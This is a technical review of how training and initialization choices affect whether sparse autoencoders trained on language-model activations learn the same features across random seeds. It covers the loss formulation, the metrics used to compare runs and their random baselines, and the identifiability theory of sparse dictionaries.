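# Training and initialization choices that make sparse autoencoders more consistent across random seeds

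## Sparse autoencoders and why two runs can disagree

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts a person can interpret. An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer produces while processing one token (a word or a piece of a word). The SAE rewrites that vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers then read the texts for which the SAE uses each direction and try to work out what it represents, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency.

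Some researchers hope to list every feature a model uses, which might let people check safety properties such as whether the model will ever lie. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) traces this line of work. The hope assumes that there is one correct list and that training finds it. One way to check is to train the SAE twice on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values, and compare the results. Consistency is the degree to which such runs learn the same set of directions.

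### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, and let the SAE have $n$ hidden units, or latents. The standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, first computes a strength $z_i$ for each latent $i$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$z_i = \max\bigl(0,\; e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\bigr)$$

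$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, v_i$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each latent has an encoder vector $e_i$, which is a row of the encoder matrix. The inner product of $e_i$ with the centred activation $x - b$, shifted by a bias $c_i$, measures how much of the latent's pattern is present. Taking the maximum with zero (ReLU) sets negative values to zero, so a latent either fires with positive strength or is inactive. The second equation is the decoder. Each latent also has a decoder vector $v_i$, which is a column of the decoder matrix. The reconstruction is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its latent, plus the offset $b$. The $n$ decoder vectors together form the dictionary.

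Training adjusts both matrices and the biases to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. On its own that goal would give no reason to use only a few latents at a time, so the recipe has to impose sparsity somehow. The standard SAE adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent strengths times a coefficient $\lambda$, which the researcher tunes by trial and error until the number of active latents looks right. The penalty only approximates a count of active latents, because it also pulls the strength of every active latent toward zero.

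A TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly. Gao and colleagues found that TopK also reconstructs better than the ReLU version at equal sparsity.

In both versions $n is usually much larger than $d$, because of the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by treating an activation as a weighted sum of fixed unit vectors, one per concept, with weights that are never negative and almost always zero. If few concepts are present at once, the overlapping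 directions interfere little with each other. To recover all of the concepts, an SAE needs at least one latent for each, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

Every vector has exactly one set of coordinates along $d$ perpendicular axes. The drawback of using more than $d$ directions is that the same vector then has infinitely many expansions, and only the sparsity requirement can single one out.

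### What the seed fixes, and which differences count

Training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Gao and colleagues choose the direction of each decoder vector uniformly at random, scale the vector to length one, and point the corresponding encoder vector in the same direction. The offset $b$ starts at a central point of the data, so its starting value depends little on the seed. In some studies, the seed also determines the order of the training data.

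Latents can match between two SAEs because both started from the same seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Balagansky and colleagues had matched latents between SAEs on neighbouring Gemma 2 layers, and Paulo and Belrose think this result likely depends on the shared seed.

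Two runs can differ in ways that have no bearing on what they learned. The order of the latents is arbitrary, because reordering the encoder's rows, its biases and the decoder's columns in the same way leaves the SAE's function unchanged. Latent 5 in one run may therefore correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Scale is also arbitrary in a ReLU SAE, since doubling a latent's encoder vector and bias while halving its decoder vector leaves the output unchanged. Under an L1 penalty, training could therefore lower the penalty by shrinking the latents' activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. *Llama Scope* (2024), a release of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, explains that common recipes prevent this by resetting every decoder vector to length one after each training step.

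After accounting for order and scale, latents from two runs can still differ in direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose give examples from both ends of the range. A latent that fires on adverbs such as "often" had a partner in the second run with the same meaning and a similarity of 0.97. But the best one-to-one pairing of the two runs matched a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations with one for stray characters inside longer words, at a similarity of 0.10. The country-name latent had no close equivalent in that pairing, and reordering the latents doesn't change this.

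### Why the starting point can decide the outcome

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps from the starting weights. Because the SAE loss is not convex, those weights can affect which solution training reaches. If the loss were convex, the starting point would matter little, since every minimum would be equally good and the average of two minima would also be a minimum. But a well-trained SAE and a copy with its latents reordered have the same low loss, while an SAE with the average of their weights mixes unrelated latents and reconstructs badly.

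Shuffled copies are harmless because they contain the same dictionary. The problem is minima that still differ however their latents are shuffled. Tang and colleagues analyse these minima for a simplified loss that is accurate when concepts are so rare that they seldom occur together. As long as the pattern of which concepts activate which latents stays fixed, this loss is convex in the decoder for a given encoder and in the encoder for a given decoder, but not in both at once. Each activation pattern has its own region of the weight space.

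Tang and colleagues' smallest example has two concepts, two latents and room for one active latent at a time. The correct solution gives each concept its own latent and has zero loss. If the first latent instead fires on both concepts and the second never fires, the best decoder vector for the first latent lies halfway between the two concept directions. Every reconstruction is then the same blend, and the loss is 1. Changing only the decoder cannot lower the loss, and neither can changing only the encoder while keeping the same activation pattern, so training can stall there. If each latent had started closer to a different concept, each would have learned one, and training could have reached the correct solution. They prove that a stalled solution with positive loss exists for every achievable way of dividing the concepts among the latents in which at least one latent covers several concepts.

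Runs can also disagree without any of them getting stuck. In the same simplified setting, the loss is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each concept's direction correctly, and many different weight settings do this when there are more latents than concepts. Tang and colleagues built synthetic data with known concept directions and obtained a loss near zero from an SAE whose learned directions matched none of them. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, states more generally that infinitely many dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction error and sparsity. It interprets a mean similarity of about 0.35 between matched latents as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions.

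The two mechanisms call for different remedies. If runs disagree because some of them stall in poor solutions, better optimization should make them agree more. But when many solutions are equally good, a lower loss will not help, and only a common starting point or an additional constraint can favour one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they measured to non-convexity and the many local optima it creates. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately, and they add that one might have expected those optima to be more similar than they were.

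### How much two runs share

In their baseline experiment, Paulo and Belrose of the research group EleutherAI changed only the random seed for the SAEs' initial weights, and every run used the same data in the same order. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP (the feed-forward part of a layer) in Pythia-160M, a small language model whose activations have 768 entries. Each SAE trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, in batches of 32 sequences of 2,049 tokens. Folder names in *sae_overlap*, EleutherAI's public repository of the trained SAEs, indicate $k = 32$, so about one latent in a thousand fires on any input.

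They paired the latents of the two runs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, and 42% of latents met this standard. The similarities formed a high cluster and a low cluster with fewer cases in between, so most latents either had a close counterpart in the other run or had nothing similar.

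They then trained seven more SAEs, nine in all, and found that about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in each other run, independently, only about 1% would lack a counterpart after eight comparisons. The chance evidently varies enormously between latents, with some turning up in nearly every run and a large group turning up almost nowhere else. The share of latents unique to one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that goes to zero. Nine runs are few for such an extrapolation, but they give no sign that a handful of extra seeds would find every latent. Many of the unique latents have clear interpretations, so they can't be dismissed as noise.

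An earlier EleutherAI blog post reported a higher share of latents in common, 53%, for the same layer, dictionary size and amount of data. It also reported that a third run cut the share of latents unique to the first from 47% to 35%, a level that the later paper reaches only with nine runs. The preprint by Paulo and Belrose (2025) already gave 42%, as does the ICLR 2026 version, and neither explains the change. The post and the paper give essentially the same rule for a shared latent and essentially the same two summary statistics: a mean similarity of 0.72 for latents on which the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and 0.33 for the rest. This hints that both percentages come from the same pair of SAEs and that the counting changed, although the authors may simply have carried over an old caption. The 42% is the figure to use because it comes from the reviewed paper.

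The overlap between runs stayed almost constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and was lower in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, two other small language models, SAEs on MLP outputs agreed more than SAEs on the residual stream (the running sum that layers read from and add to), but in Pythia they did not.

### Wider dictionaries share less

The lowest headline figure comes from the largest model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, where two SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP shared only 30% of them. Besides having wider SAEs, this experiment used a model some fifty times larger than the baseline's and training text from a different corpus, so width alone may not explain the low overlap. Paulo and Belrose describe all their SAEs as having 36 latents per input dimension, but the sizes work out to about 43 for the Pythia baseline and 32 for Llama.

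Paulo and Belrose got cleaner evidence by varying the number of latents on Pythia-160M while holding the other settings fixed. The fraction of latents shared between runs fell as the dictionary grew. The blog post adds that this result does not depend on the 0.7 threshold. At 131,000 latents, more than 30% failed to match even when the only requirement was that the encoder and decoder pairings agree. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. One plausible reason is that a larger dictionary tends to replace a general latent with several specific ones, and there are many ways to split it.

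The experiment cannot rule out that part of the drop in agreement occurs because the wider SAEs were further from convergence. Agreement between seeds rises with training time, and all the SAEs in the width comparison trained on 8 billion tokens, although larger dictionaries need more. Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. By that rule, going from 4,000 to 131,000 latents requires about eight times as much data. Agreement clearly falls with width at a fixed data budget, but it is unknown how much of the drop would remain if every SAE were trained to convergence.

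Width is an awkward setting to adjust for consistency, because a narrow dictionary has fewer latents to cover what the model represents. Researchers have more freedom with the other training choices. They choose the decoder's starting values, whether the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose, how many latents may fire on an input, whether to enforce that number with an L1 penalty or TopK, and how long to train. They must also deal with dead latents, which never or almost never fire, and they may penalize large weights.

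## How agreement between two dictionaries is measured

To tell whether a training choice makes runs agree more, researchers need to measure how similar two dictionaries are. The common measures summarize the same table of feature similarities in different ways, so one pair of SAEs can score 0.87 on one measure and 0.67 on another.

### From a table of similarities to a score

Call the decoder vectors of one run $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and those of the other $b_1, \dots, b_n$. Comparing every latent of run A with every latent of run B gives an $n \times n$ matrix of cosine similarities:

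$$S_{ij} = \frac{|a_i \cdot b_j|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

Dividing by the vectors' lengths removes differences of scale. Taking the absolute value treats a vector and its opposite as the same direction, a convention from independent component analysis, where a component can have either sign. But the latents of a ReLU SAE are never negative, so flipping a decoder vector changes what it adds to the reconstruction. Some studies, including *PhysSAE*, keep the sign.

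The simplest summary looks up each latent's nearest neighbour in the other run and averages the similarities. This is the mean maximum cosine similarity, or MMCS:

$$\text{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j S_{ij}$$

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used these nearest-neighbour similarities to compare SAEs trained on GPT-2 small from different seeds. Ordinary SAEs learned similar directions from two seeds, but SAEs trained only to preserve the language model's output did not.

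Several latents in run A can have the same nearest neighbour in run B, and MMCS then counts that neighbour several times. Hungarian matching prevents this by giving each latent exactly one partner and choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity. The average over that pairing is the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient, or PW-MCC, which Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose as a standard score:

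$$\text{PW-MCC}(A, B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} S_{i,\pi(i)}$$

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing of latents without trying every one, in time that grows as $n^3$ for dictionaries of $n$ latents. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core CPU to compare two of their largest dictionaries, which have 65,536 latents each.

A case with three latents per run shows how the two scores come apart. Rows are the latents of run A and columns those of run B:

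$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.20 & 0.10 \\ 0.90 & 0.30 & 0.15 \\ 0.05 & 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest entries in the rows are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75, so the MMCS from A to B is their mean, 0.87. But the first two latents of A are both closest to the first latent of B, and under one-to-one matching only one of them can be matched to it. The matching with the highest total is the diagonal, 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.75, which gives a PW-MCC of 0.67. MMCS also depends on the direction of the comparison. From B to A, the largest entries in the columns are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.75, and the score drops to 0.67 because the second latent of B has no close counterpart in A. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the two directions, which would give 0.77 here.

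PW-MCC can never exceed MMCS, since a latent's assigned partner is at best its nearest neighbour. The gap can be small on real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that, for the vast majority of latents, the partner assigned by the Hungarian algorithm was as similar as the nearest neighbour.

With synthetic data, researchers know the true directions and can match a learned dictionary to those instead. Song and colleagues call this score GT-MCC, for ground truth. If the two dictionaries differ in size, the score averages over only as many pairs as there are directions in the smaller one. In one of their comparisons, SAEs with 160 latents learned 80 true directions and reached a GT-MCC of 0.95 but a PW-MCC of 0.77. They attribute the gap to ambiguity over which latents a run selects when it has more than it needs. But GT-MCC averages over only the 80 best-fitting latents, while PW-MCC averages over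 all 160, so the two scores would probably differ even if those 80 were the same in every run.

### The 0.7 threshold

Paulo and Belrose report a fraction instead of an average. With $\pi_{\text{dec}}$ and $\pi_{\text{enc}}$ for the decoder and encoder pairings, their rule for a shared latent becomes:

$$\text{shared} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\bigl\{\, i : \pi_{\text{dec}}(i) = \pi_{\text{enc}}(i),\; S^{\text{dec}}_{i,\pi(i)} \ge 0.7,\; S^{\text{enc}}_{i,\pi(i)} \ge 0.7 \,\bigr\}$$

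A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so the cutoff is not strict. It worked in their baseline because the similarities formed a high cluster and a low one. When many latents have similarities near 0.7, a small shift could greatly change the fraction above the cutoff. Reporting the fraction at several cutoffs guards against this, as *PhysSAE* does at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports a "fraction paired", the fraction of latents whose nearest neighbour has a similarity above 0.7. This measure doesn't require one-to-one matches, so in the three-latent example all of A's latents would count as paired, while at most two could count as shared.

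The mean similarity and the fraction of latents above a threshold can also rank two recipes in opposite orders. Suppose half of the latents match at 0.95 and half at 0.25 under one recipe, while every latent matches at 0.65 under another. The second recipe has the higher mean, 0.65 against 0.60, but none of its latents pass the threshold, while up to half of the first recipe's do. A researcher who wants to reuse labels from one run in another would prefer the first recipe.

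### What two random dictionaries would score

Two dictionaries of random directions score above zero, because the nearest of thousands of random directions is always somewhat close. This score, the random-dictionary null, follows from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres.

Fix one latent's direction in $d$ dimensions and draw another direction uniformly at random. Their cosine $Z$ has mean zero and variance $1/d$. The probability that its absolute value exceeds some level $t$ has a known form, which *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of text search, derives for a baseline of its own:

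$$p_d(t) = \Pr(|Z| > t) = I_{1-t^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the regularized incomplete beta function, available in any statistics package. If the other dictionary has $n$ independent random directions, the probability that none of them exceeds $t$ is $(1 - p_d(t))^n$. The expected similarity of the nearest one is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{j \le n} |Z_j|\Bigr] = \int_0^1 \Bigl(1 - \bigl(1 - p_d(t)\bigr)^n\Bigr)\, dt$$

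Every latent has the same expectation, so this is also the expected MMCS. For $d = 512$ and $n = 16{,}384$ it comes to 0.18. A typical random pair in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.04, and searching through 16,384 candidates raises that fourfold. The rough rule $\sqrt{2 \ln n / d}$ gives 0.19, slightly too high, but it shows how the null depends on the two sizes:

| Dimensions $d$ | Directions $n$ | Expected MMCS of random dictionaries |
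|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,024 | 0.30 |
| 512 | 2,048 | 0.16 |
| 512 | 16,384 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 131,072 | 0.20 |
| 768 | 32,768 | 0.15 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.07 |

Widening the dictionary slowly raises the score expected by chance, while quadrupling the dimension halves it. A raw score of 0.3 is what chance gives for about a thousand latents in 128 dimensions, but it is four times the chance score for 131,072 latents in 4,096 dimensions. The chance score for PW-MCC is a little lower because one-to-one matching pairs some latents with latents other than their nearest neighbours. The shared fraction has the advantage that, with a cutoff of 0.7, its chance score is practically zero in hundreds of dimensions. Chance agreement is much higher in very small synthetic problems, such as the 16 true directions in 8 dimensions that Song and colleagues begin with. Random dictionaries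 there have an expected MMCS of 0.68, so a middling score is much weaker evidence of agreement than the same score on a language model.

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derives the null from the same order statistics, reports that it matches empirical baselines to within 0.03% for 128 to 1,024 dimensions, and expresses scores as multiples of it. TopK SAEs on a small 128-dimensional transformer levelled off at an MMCS of 0.73, or 2.44 times random, which implies a null of 0.30. The highest possible multiple depends on the null. Two identical dictionaries reach only 3.3 times random with a null of 0.30, but 14 times with a null of 0.07. Liu's result of 4.3 to 4.7 times random on Pythia-410M, whose activations have 1,024 dimensions, therefore doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement than 2.44 times on the small model. Rescaling the score so that chance is 0 and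 identity is 1 makes models of different sizes easier to compare.

Other measures require their own nulls. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the subspaces spanned by selected groups of decoder vectors in different runs. Two random subspaces of dimensions $p$ and $q$ have an expected agreement of $\max(p,q)/d$. The observed agreement is much lower for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.358) than for GPT-2 (0.683), but only Qwen-2.5-7B clearly exceeds chance, because its null is 0.041 and GPT-2's is 0.592.

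All of these nulls assume that directions are spread evenly through the space, which may not be true of trained dictionaries. If the activations have a large mean that isn't subtracted, many decoder vectors can point partly toward it. Suppose each has a cosine of 0.6 with the mean and is otherwise random. Any two of them then have an expected cosine of 0.36, even before nearest neighbours are selected. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) identifies this effect as one reason scores are inflated for methods that keep decoder vectors near the data mean. The random-dictionary null is therefore a minimum check, and a stricter baseline would use directions with the same mean and spread as the trained ones.

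### Pairwise scores from a few seeds

Three runs give three pairs to compare, and the nine runs of Paulo and Belrose give 36. Each run is in eight of those 36 pairs, so the scores are not independent, and one badly trained run would lower all eight of its scores.

A simple model shows how much treating pairs as independent understates the error. Let the score of runs A and B be $\mu + u_A + u_B$, where $u$ is a run's tendency to agree with others and has variance $\sigma^2$. The mean over all pairs of $r$ runs then has variance $4\sigma^2/r$. Treating the pairs as independent gives $4\sigma^2/\bigl(r(r-1)\bigr)$ instead, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{r-1}$, about 2.8 for nine runs. Chance differences between individual pairs would shrink this factor, but having more pairs would still not make up for having too few runs. Leaving out one run at a time and recomputing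 the mean gives a more realistic standard error.

Studies also differ in what they vary between runs. *Ablating Archetypes* separates the starting weights from the order of the training batches and finds that papers on consistency mix the two. Archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder vector from fixed reference points in the data, start every run with the same decoder, while other SAEs start each run with a new random one. Comparing decoder vectors after training therefore favours archetypal SAEs.

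### What decoder vectors leave out

A latent's decoder vector is the direction it adds to the reconstruction, and the encoder determines which inputs it is active on. Two latents can therefore add the same direction on different inputs. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, argues that the usual cosine scores conflate the direction a latent adds with the inputs that activate it.

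*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) shows that two latents can have identical decoder vectors but different effects on a model's output. Li deliberately broke copies of trained SAEs for image models by shuffling the encoder vectors among the latents while leaving every decoder vector in place. Each latent's decoder similarity to its match in the copy was 1, so PW-MCC would have been perfect. Li then removed a latent's contribution at one layer, ran the rest of the image model and recorded the change in its output. Removing the matched latent in the copy did not reproduce that change for any of 640 pairs.

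Independently trained SAEs fell in between. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and tested 2,560 matched pairs per setting. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. The pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70%. No pair passed when the second SAE had a random, frozen decoder. In these settings, every passing pair had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, but at one layer 208 of 512 such pairs still failed.

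The reason shows already at the edited layer. Let $c$ be the cosine of the two decoder vectors, $\rho$ the cosine of the two latents' strengths across tokens, and $r$ the ratio of the overall sizes of those strengths. The squared difference between what the two latents add, relative to the first, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Whatever the value of $r$, this layer error cannot fall below $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51 even if the two latents fire identically. For the error to be below 0.25, $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. Li added this measure after the first results and used it to predict the outcome of the output test. The predictions were wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The SAEs were small, with at most 6,144 latents and 4,000 training images, so the pass rates are weak evidence about language models,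 but the lower bound on the error holds for any SAE.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares dictionaries trained on the language model Pythia-160M by both decoder similarity and the correlation of their latents' activation strengths. The two measures can give different results. With about 3,000 latents and 32 active, TopK SAEs and matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, both have a decoder score of 0.84, but the activation score is 0.78 for TopK and 0.51 for matching pursuit. The matching-pursuit dictionaries also contain 874 near-duplicate latents on average, compared with 15 for TopK. The paper calls its activation score "MCC", but it is a different quantity from the MCC of Song and colleagues.

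Decoder similarity still carries information about meaning. In *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the PW-MCC paper, a language model rated the similarity of matched latents' automatic explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine between 0.58 and 1 averaged 8.28, and pairs below 0.12 averaged 1.71. Each average covers only 20 pairs, and the top range is too wide to show whether 0.7 is a good cutoff.

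*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* turns Liu's null into a design for benchmarks. It reports every consistency score against a random-dictionary null for that particular metric and treats scores from overlapping pairs of seeds as dependent. Because nearest-neighbour scores can count one latent many times, it also includes one-to-one matching. It then adds checks that do not rest on decoder geometry:

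- Held-out activation agreement compares the strengths of matched latents on data that neither SAE trained on.
- Firing overlap asks whether matched latents are active on the same inputs, whatever their strengths.
- Causal tests intervene on matched latents and compare the effects on the model, as Li's removals do.
- Synthetic ground truth shows whether runs that agree have also found the right directions, since two runs can share an error.

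The design also includes streaming controls, presumably runs on freshly generated activations rather than a stored set. The extra checks changed the conclusions drawn from the paper's own experiments. When computation was limited, reconstruction could look converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the null. After longer training, the activation and functional measures lagged behind the decoder score. A rise in PW-MCC or MMCS alone may therefore overstate how closely two runs agree.

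### Which study uses which measure

The main studies of consistency report different quantities, often under similar names:

| Study | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | PW-MCC, the mean absolute decoder cosine after one-to-one matching |
| Paulo and Belrose | The fraction of latents shared at 0.7 in both encoder and decoder |
| Liu | MMCS of decoder vectors, relative to random dictionaries |
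| *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* | Two-way MMCS, the fraction with a neighbour above 0.7, and the shared fraction |
| *Beyond SAEs* | A decoder cosine score and a correlation of latent strengths |
| Li | The fraction of matched pairs whose removal has nearly the same effect |

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) scores individual latents instead of whole dictionaries. For each latent, it estimates the probability that a similar one reappears in an independently trained SAE, which lets researchers study what the stable latents have in common.

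Studies also differ in which latents they count. The weight-regularization study defines a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1. Excluding latents that never learned anything can raise the agreement score even if the remaining latents are unchanged.

Song and colleagues cite the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Llama as evidence of the problem, and their own PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M as evidence that high consistency is attainable. The two numbers are on different scales, because the first is the share of latents above a cutoff and the second is an average of cosines. They also come from different models and dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose did find 42% of latents shared on Pythia-160M, but the two studies trained their SAEs on different layers and with different amounts of data, so it is still impossible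 to tell from these scores whose SAEs agreed more.

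## When sparse data fix a unique dictionary

Two runs can be expected to agree only if one dictionary fits the data better than all others. Research on sparse coding, which predates SAEs, has found conditions under which this is true of sparse data, even when the dictionary has more directions than dimensions. Song and colleagues use these conditions to explain why TopK SAEs can be consistent. The mathematics is sound, but a TopK SAE cannot meet all of the conditions exactly.

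### The spark of a dictionary

The $n$ decoder vectors are the columns of a matrix $A$ with $d$ rows. A code $z$ is a list of $n$ latent strengths, and it is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of them are nonzero. Without the offset, the reconstruction is $Az$.

Suppose two different $k$-sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ produce the same vector. Then $A(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so some set of at most $2k$ columns of $A$ is linearly dependent. The size of the smallest dependent set is called the spark of $A$. Every $k$-sparse code is therefore the only one that produces its vector if

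$$\text{spark}(A) > 2k$$

The converse also holds, because any dependent set of up to $2k$ columns can be split into two halves that give two different codes for the same vector.

This requirement is mild for random directions. Any nine vectors in 8 dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 9. Sixteen random directions reach that maximum with probability one, which makes codes with up to four active latents unique. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that almost every matrix satisfies the condition when $d$ is at least $2k$. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, that allows $k$ up to 384.

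Trained dictionaries are not random, though. Two latents with the same direction reduce the spark to 2, and near-duplicates come close to breaking the condition. Checking the condition for a given matrix is NP-hard, which makes it impractical to verify for a large SAE. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries for which sparse codes are unique.

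### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

The spark condition concerns codes for a known dictionary, but an SAE has to learn the dictionary too. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the same condition is enough to determine the dictionary if the data are varied. Suppose a dictionary $A$ with spark above $2k$ generated the data from a suitable set of $k$-sparse codes. Then any dictionary $B$ with the same number of columns that reproduces the data exactly from $k$-sparse codes equals $A$ up to reordering and rescaling of the columns.

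When each data point uses only one dictionary direction ($k = 1$), it lies on a line through the origin along that direction, so the data trace out the directions themselves. When $k = 2$, each point lies in a plane spanned by two directions. Enough points fix each plane, and direction 1 is the line where the plane of directions 1 and 2 meets the plane of directions 1 and 3. For larger $k$, the same argument uses intersections of $k$-dimensional subspaces.

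An alternative dictionary could use different sets of columns for points from the same subspace. But there are only $\binom{n}{k}$ sets of $k$ columns, so if a subspace contains $k\binom{n}{k}$ points, the alternative dictionary must use the same set for at least $k$ of them. Those $k$ points force the subspace spanned by that set to coincide with the original.

If directions 1 and 2 only ever occur together, the data determine the plane they span but not the directions themselves, so the dictionary is not unique. Two runs could find the same plane and describe it with different pairs of directions.

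If two SAEs trained from different seeds both reproduce such data exactly, both have learned the dictionary $A$, so their PW-MCC is 1.

### The round-trip argument

Song and colleagues state the theorem in a form that requires the learned dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition too. To show that a TopK SAE can do so, they introduce the round-trip property: decoding any $k$-sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code. With $E$ for the encoder,

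$$E(Az) = z \quad \text{for every } k\text{-sparse } z$$

The spark condition follows because if $Az = Az'$, the encoder receives the same input and gives the same output, so $z = z'$. According to the paper, the round trip holds if the SAE has zero reconstruction error and every possible $k$-sparse code occurs as the encoding of some training example.

In the 2025 preprint, Song and colleagues concluded that TopK training "directly optimizes for the mathematical prerequisites required by the identifiability theorem". They are more careful in the reviewed version, where they call the conditions sufficient, require only an approximate round trip, and treat high PW-MCC on language models as empirical evidence of approximate consistency. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) still repeats the stronger reading, in which exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error guarantee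 unique features.

No TopK SAE with the usual encoder has the round-trip property when $k$ is at least 2 and there are more latents than dimensions. The encoder multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, adds biases $c$ and keeps the $k$ largest entries, so given $Az$ it selects from the entries of $WAz + c$. Suppose the active latents of $z$ form the set $S$. The round trip requires the encoder to select $S$ and return the right strengths, so the entries of $WAz + c$ on $S$ must equal those of $z$. This must remain true as the strengths vary, which is possible only if the biases on $S$ are zero and the block of $WA$ with rows and columns in $S$ is an identity matrix.

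When $k \ge 2$, any two latents occur together in some $S$. Every diagonal entry of $WA$ must therefore be 1 and every other entry 0:

$$WA = I_n$$

But $WA$ maps $n$ strengths into $d$ dimensions and back, so its rank is at most $d$. The identity matrix has rank $n$, so $WA$ can't equal it when $n > d$.

The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof takes inner products with the decoder vectors themselves, so $WA = I_n$ would require all decoder vectors to be perpendicular. Suppose two decoder vectors of length one have a cosine of 0.3 and both latents have strength 1. Each inner product is then 1.3, with 1 from its own latent and 0.3 from the other. A separately trained encoder can reduce this interference for some pairs of latents but cannot remove it for all of them.

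The argument does not apply when $k = 1$, because no two latents are active together. The diagonal entries of $WA$ must still be 1, but the off-diagonal entries only need to be smaller in magnitude, so an encoder that is the transpose of the decoder works for any distinct unit directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise proves full recovery in the limit where inputs almost always contain a single feature, under conditions on how the features overlap.

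O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) had already proved a closely related result in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Classical sparse coding solves a new optimization problem for each input, while an SAE spreads, or amortizes, that work over all inputs by learning one fast encoder. The amortization gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones. O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity must have a gap when at least two features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions. As in the argument above, this is because the values before the nonlinearity span too few dimensions.

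The size of the violation depends on the dimensions. If the diagonal of $WA$ is 1, the mean square of the other entries is at least

$$\frac{n - d}{d\,(n - 1)}$$

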